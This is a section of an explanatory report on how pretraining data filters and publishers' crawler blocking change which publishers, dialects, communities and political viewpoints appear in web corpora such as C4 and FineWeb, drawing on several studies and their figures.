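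In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether large models need quality filters. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter, which only checked for common English words such as "the" and "of", kept half of the text. The strictest, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of various sizes on each version until the results stopped improving or the computing budget ran out.

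The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text. From about 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, so the test did not obviously favour unfiltered training.

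Much of the explanation is that filtering leaves too little text. A model trained on 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered sample about 15 times, or DCLM's selection about 700 times. Further repetition teaches it very little, while the rejected pages still contain new information. Even adding pages whose words were in random order improved models of 330 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from such a page that "France" and "Paris" are related.

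The result applies to developers who have a lot of computing power relative to their supply of text. The team repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and estimated that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a large Common Crawl collection would start to beat training on a version with RefinedWeb's filters at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is roughly 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on the whole collection, which is about $1.4\times10^{27}$ operations by their rule of six operations per parameter and token. Below the estimated threshold, filtering should still help.

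This study did not measure political leaning either, and a model that predicts left-wing and right-wing sites equally well may still give answers that lean towards whichever side supplied more of its text. Mohri and colleagues also accept that some data could do harm, such as false content that looks exactly like good text, although they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. Slanted news is more like such content than like random words, because it often looks just like other news.

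Quality filters help large models less than small ones, while filters against medical knowledge affect large models more. Both results fit the idea that larger models learn more from whatever text they have. They can learn from a messy page that would only make a small model worse, and they lose more when a subject is missing. If the same is true of political viewpoints, experiments with small models will underestimate how much a filter changes the politics of a large one.

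## Which publishers and communities each filter leaves out

A filter can only choose among pages that a crawler has collected, and many news publishers now block crawlers using robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but research from 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl generally obey these files. News sites that name an AI crawler in the file usually block it from the whole site. The result resembles a domain-level filter applied by the publisher instead of the developer.

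### News sites that block crawlers

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets, collected in September 2025, with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the outlets' political bias and accuracy. Of these outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for gathering training data, but the rate varied widely.

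| Rating of the outlet | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Suppose there were 100 outlets of each leaning, all the same size. After blocking, the crawler could still visit 42 neutral, 80 left-leaning and 96 right-leaning outlets. The neutral share would fall from a third to 19%, and there would be about five left-leaning outlets for every six right-leaning ones.

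The evidence for the loss of neutral outlets is stronger than the evidence for the tilt to the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at 15,200 domains with Twitter audience scores, which again run from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). Of the domains scoring between −0.5 and 0.5, 18.5% blocked GPTBot. The rate was 7.3% for domains further left and 7.0% for those further right, so on this measure the two sides block about equally often.

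GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI's models, but open corpora such as FineWeb depend on Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Blocking of CCBot follows a similar pattern by audience score, and it was rare until recently. In September 2022, 2.6% of domains with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with partisan audiences blocked it.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, also using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, rose from 5% to 48% among reputable sites and from 1% to 3% among misinformation sites. The researchers concluded that popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, although larger publishers may have more staff to maintain robots.txt files. Of the 14 most popular misinformation sites they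 could reach, 10 set no limits on AI crawlers.

Robots.txt files may exaggerate the difference between what crawlers can collect from reputable sites and from misinformation sites, because some servers refuse crawlers that the file doesn't mention. To test this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. For the other crawler, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. They did not run this test for CCBot.

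Licensing deals also affect which newspapers a developer can collect. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Washington Post allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. A small developer that relies on public archives may therefore have a different selection of newspapers from OpenAI, even if both use the same filters.

### Changes in FineWeb's sources

If moderate sites block crawlers, partisan sites should make up a larger share of the remaining data. In FineWeb, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that domains with partisan audiences supplied 27.7% of tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. They explicitly do not claim that blocking caused the increase.

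These percentages need care, because the paper contains three sets of figures that don't match.

| How the sites were classified | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By audience score | 2020 to 2025 | Partisan domains from 27.7% to 31.0% |
| By Media Bias/Fact Check | 2020 to 2025 | "Hyperpartisan" right from 19.3% to 24.8%, left from 18.9% to 22.4% |
| By audience score, in the paper's discussion | Before and after 2023 | Partisan left up 54.6%, partisan right up 43.5%, balanced down 11.3% |

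If the three groups make up the whole, the relative changes in the last row imply that partisan domains started at between 17% and 21%, well below 27.7%. The different periods might account for some of the gap, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The paper also doesn't state what the percentages are shares of. They are probably shares of the text from sites that have a rating, not of all FineWeb text. The Guardian, one of the largest sites in such corpora, supplied only 0.12% of the random sample in Shum and colleagues' experiment, so a few thousand news outlets are very unlikely to supply the 38% that the second row implies for 2020. But the paper also reports that outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of tokens, which looks like a share of the whole corpus.

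If the first row does refer only to rated sites, the partisan share could rise without any growth in partisan text. Losing 15% of the text from balanced sites would account for the whole increase. At the blocking rates above, 18.5% of the balanced text and about 7% of the partisan text would disappear, raising the partisan share from 27.7% to 30.4%, which is close to the whole increase. Blocking is therefore a plausible explanation, though the calculation assumes that blocked sites are of average size and that sites block CCBot as often as GPTBot.

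The paper calls these sites "hyperpartisan", which is also misleading because the measure is based on who shares a link. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group include "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale", and those of the right-leaning group include "Christ" with "Jesus". The groups evidently contain universities and churches as well as partisan news sites.

State media provide separate evidence that publishers' withdrawals have changed FineWeb. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the corpus for outlets that governments own or fund, and separated editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, from state-controlled ones, such as RT. In English, state-controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the latest jump came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets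 fell several-fold while the number from state-controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

The 93% figure depends partly on how outlets are labeled. The team applied its 2025 ratings, which count Voice of America as state-controlled, to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State media also make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in the English corpus, so this shift affects the model's overall text much less than its text on subjects that state media cover heavily.

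Common Crawl's separate news archive may have the same problem. *Infini-News*, a searchable version of that archive from May 2026, comes with a warning that its mix of publishers from late 2023 onwards may underrepresent outlets that block CCBot.

### Sites that no page filter can restore

If the regional newspaper with the rent-control article blocks CCBot, the crawl will contain no text from its site, and loosening the filter can't add any. A developer can give more weight to similar newspapers that remain, but they won't have covered the same council meeting.

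Older archives still contain some of the missing text, from before sites began blocking crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from addresses that CCBot is no longer allowed to visit. News agency reports also remain available on other sites. Neither source provides a newspaper's own reporting on recent events, so the balance of a corpus may differ between old and new topics.

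The loss does not show up in quality scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples from each year and found that the share of text that passed rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A developer who watched only this share would conclude that the crawl was improving.

Publishers who block crawlers have chosen to keep their text out of the training data, and overriding that choice to improve political balance would raise obvious objections. The developer can only buy a licence or do without the text. Writers whose pages a filter rejects usually had no say in the decision and don't know about it.

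### C4's list of forbidden words

C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of about 400 obscene or offensive terms. The first large study of what a page filter removes examined this very crude filter.

 Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without this rule and compared the two versions.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were therefore long, with about 1,400 tokens on average compared with 430 for the rest. A rule that needs only one match will always hit long documents more often. If a listed word turns up once in every 20,000 words of ordinary text, the chance of finding at least one in a document of $n$ words is roughly

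$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{n},$$

which is 2% for a 400-word news report and 22% for a 5,000-word court ruling or magazine feature.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage. When the team read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people, they found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

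The team also estimated which variety of English each document was written in, using a model that had learned from tweets and census data.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages, but measurement error probably doesn't account for all of a difference this large. Still, the list explains little of why African American English is so rare in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the remaining documents, and at these removal rates it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage must come from earlier filtering steps, from what people publish on websites, or from errors in the dialect model.

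Nobody measured the political leaning of the removed pages. Filtering out text about gay rights could remove writing by both supporters and opponents, and You and colleagues found that C4 still leaned left on LGBTQ rights. The clearer political effect is that the corpus has less text about gay rights and less text by LGBTQ people.

### Quality scores and school newspapers

GPT-3's developers used a quality classifier instead of a word list. They trained it to recognize text similar to a trusted collection of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from its published description and examined which text it scored highly.

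The trusted collection already had a political leaning. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times together supplied 5.3% of the documents in an open copy of its Reddit part. Reddit's users also leaned liberal, with 43% calling themselves liberal and 19% conservative in a 2016 survey.

To see whose writing the classifier favoured, the team scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful here because they cover similar subjects everywhere and the researchers could match each school to census data. They then estimated how much each feature of a school's area changed its average score, holding the others constant:

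- A school in a completely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than one in a completely urban county.
- Each rise of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree added about one point, as did a doubling of home values.
- Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones.

The effects are modest, and together the features explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but this is a simple correlation, and the main analysis doesn't include voting. Because cities tend to vote Democratic, the classifier may have been responding to urban writing rather than to politics. A county's vote is also weak evidence of the views in a student's article.

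An article's subject affected its score far more than place did. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. The filter would therefore have increased the share of political opinion among the students' columns. Writing in the first or second person lowered an article's score by about five points, which would affect a personal account of losing a home more than a policy essay about housing.

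Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for 9,900 articles from news sites with high factual ratings and for 7,700 from sites with low ones. A misleading article could therefore pass the filter if it was professionally written.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow sample. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location where possible, and ran ten quality and language filters on one other page from the same site.

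To compare filters with different scales, researchers kept the top-scoring 10% of pages under each classifier and compared the topics that remained. A classifier trained on GPT-3's trusted collection kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, and one trained only on Reddit-linked pages kept 32%. One trained only on Wikipedia kept at most 18% and gave higher scores to pages about research, film and music. Switching the reference collection from Reddit-linked pages to Wikipedia can therefore nearly halve the amount of news that passes.

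These results only partly support the worry that quality filters push a corpus to the left by removing blogs and religious text. With three of the classifiers, dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 16% to 21% of the pages in the blog topic, but MassiveText's hand-written rules removed fewer blogs than almost any other topic. A filter that scores how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia favored church websites, placing 19% of their pages in the top 10%. The pages in the blog topic are mostly personal rather than political, so these figures don't show how the filters treat conservative opinion sites.

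MassiveText's rules also removed a larger share of organisations' pages (28.3%) than of individuals' (25.9%), although the researchers had expected individuals to lose more. One reason is that many organisations are shops, with short pages full of product names.

A page's location affected whether it was removed mainly through the language filters. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as an English page from Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the filter misclassified as foreign text. An English-language newspaper in Taiwan could lose pages this way regardless of the quality of its journalism.

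### Later pipelines

The three studies describe filters from 2019 to 2023, and developers have since replaced some of them. FineWeb doesn't use a list of forbidden words, and its threshold for classifying text as English is 0.65, compared with 0.99 for C4, although the two classifiers' scores aren't directly comparable. Unlike some earlier filters, FineWeb-Edu doesn't use links from Reddit to define quality.

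FineWeb uses many of MassiveText's rules, so Lucy and colleagues' results for those rules still apply to it. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on well-rated Reddit answers, so Reddit users' taste again influences which pages are kept. *CuraWeb*'s safety score could exclude a long page about sexual health, much as C4's word list did. Nobody seems to have repeated the school-newspaper test on these newer classifiers.

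The most recent broad test, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), covers filters against harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They identified the people mentioned on the pages, looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, and ran seven filters. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for related minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

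| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

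Harm filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, as Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize, but the quality filters have a larger effect in the other direction. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions in the samples. C4's word list would lower this to 21.2%, and the quality classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. Text filtered by both might therefore have a larger share of mentions of women than the raw crawl.

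The comparison understates the word list's effect in C4, because the researchers removed single sentences while C4 drops the whole page. A developer would want some of the removals. For example, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Other removals are mistakes. The phrases that most often triggered the hate-speech list include "slave", "married to" and "of white", which would catch much history and biography.

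Different harm filters also flag different sentences. Only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by the classifier behind the Pile. Quality filters cannot replace harm filters, since the one based on Reddit links kept 69% of the harmful sentences but only 55% of all sentences. None of these tests covered political leaning, though heated political writing is an obvious candidate for such errors.

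### Which errors outsiders can find

A publisher can look up its own name in a list of sites, ask why it is there and point to articles that contradict the rating. In 2025, State Media Monitor, the database behind Li and colleagues' study, reclassified Voice of America's parent agency as state-controlled, and about nine million English pages in FineWeb changed category at once. Anyone can see and dispute that decision, but a developer who slightly raised the threshold of a page classifier could remove just as many pages without anybody outside the company noticing.

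The disadvantage is that a site rule also removes a site's neutral reports, as in the earlier example with two sites. The loss is worst where there are few alternatives. Li and colleagues measured how much of the web text in FineWeb's multilingual version comes from state media:

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Of these, from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
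| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

A ban on all state-funded media would remove a sizeable part of the Māori and Scottish Gaelic text, all of it from independent public broadcasters. A ban on only state-controlled outlets would keep this text but remove about a tenth of the Uyghur pages. Those pages may well contain propaganda that a model trained on them might repeat, but they also contain weather reports, sport and everyday vocabulary, which a model can hardly do without when the language has so little text. A page filter could in principle separate the propaganda from the rest, if someone built a reliable slant classifier for Uyghur.

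Most small sites have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covers a few thousand outlets, while Wettig and colleagues' sample alone had millions of small domains. How a filter treats unrated sites probably affects more small publishers than the ratings do. An allowlist excludes all unrated sites, while a blocklist admits them all, including new propaganda sites.

Page filters avoid these problems because they treat an unknown blog the same as a newspaper. Their errors are harder to find because they are spread over millions of pages. Dodge and colleagues could detect the effect on African American English only because C4's rules were public and they could run the pipeline without the word list. Most developers no longer make such a test possible. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones usually describe their filters in general terms and rarely release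 the code. They found no description of a harm filter in some reports, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Developers could publish the share of pages that a page filter keeps from each large site, which would let publishers check how the filter treats them without revealing the classifier. A random sample of 1,000 pages per site gives that share to within about three percentage points. Covering all 3,668 outlets in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data would therefore mean scoring under four million pages, a small fraction of the billions that a pipeline already scores.

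Checking whether a filter leaves out a community is harder when the community doesn't have its own websites. If 0.07% of documents are in African American English, a tester would have to draw about 1.4 million documents at random to find 1,000 in that dialect. It makes more sense to collect test texts directly and run the filter on those, as Gururangan and colleagues did with school newspapers.

### Balance, accuracy and representativeness

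People who call a filter unfair may have different aims in mind, and no single filter can fully satisfy all of them.

Political balance means giving left and right similar weight. The case for it is that one model may answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and a lean in its training text could nudge all of them the same way. Users are also less likely to trust a model that describes their side's arguments badly. But balance needs a reference point, and the political midpoint differs from country to country. Balancing can also mean giving extra weight to weak sources because the better ones on one side are few or have blocked the crawler.

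Factual accuracy is the filtering aim with the most obvious justification, since a false claim about a vaccine does harm whichever side it comes from. Site ratings also work best for this aim, because fact-checkers can assess an outlet's record over years, whereas a page classifier usually can't tell whether a quotation is invented. Gururangan and colleagues' comparison of reliable and unreliable news suggests that ordinary quality scores won't separate the two. The objections to site ratings are that they reflect the raters' judgement, that readers tend to trust news that agrees with them, and that unreliable sites also print accurate agency reports. An allowlist of highly rated outlets would also leave very little text. If these outlets supply only 0.26% of FineWeb, accuracy ratings are more useful for excluding the worst sites or weighting sites differently.

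A representative corpus reflects the people who use the language. Dodge and colleagues argue that a model trained without a community's writing will work badly for that community in tasks such as translation or search. Deciding what to represent is difficult, partly because the raw web is not a fair sample of English speakers either. C4 had 0.03% as many pages hosted in Nigeria as in the United States, although many Nigerian sites may use foreign servers. Including more text about a minority does not help that minority if the text is insulting, so developers still have to check what it contains.

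These aims conflict in practice. In Braghieri and colleagues' data, about three times as many American political articles leaned left as right. A corpus that represents what the large outlets publish would keep that ratio. Balancing the corpus would mean dropping two thirds of the left-leaning articles or repeating the right-leaning ones almost three times, regardless of which articles are true. Removing the sites with the worst factual records would change the proportions again, in a direction that depends on whose ratings the developer uses.

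The best kind of filter also depends on the aim. Site ratings suit accuracy, because a record of errors belongs to a publisher. Balancing political slant also requires page scores, because most of the variation in slant is within sites. For representativeness, testing a filter on text from the communities it might exclude matters more than whether it scores sites or pages. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and they ask developers to explain why they include or exclude each kind of text.
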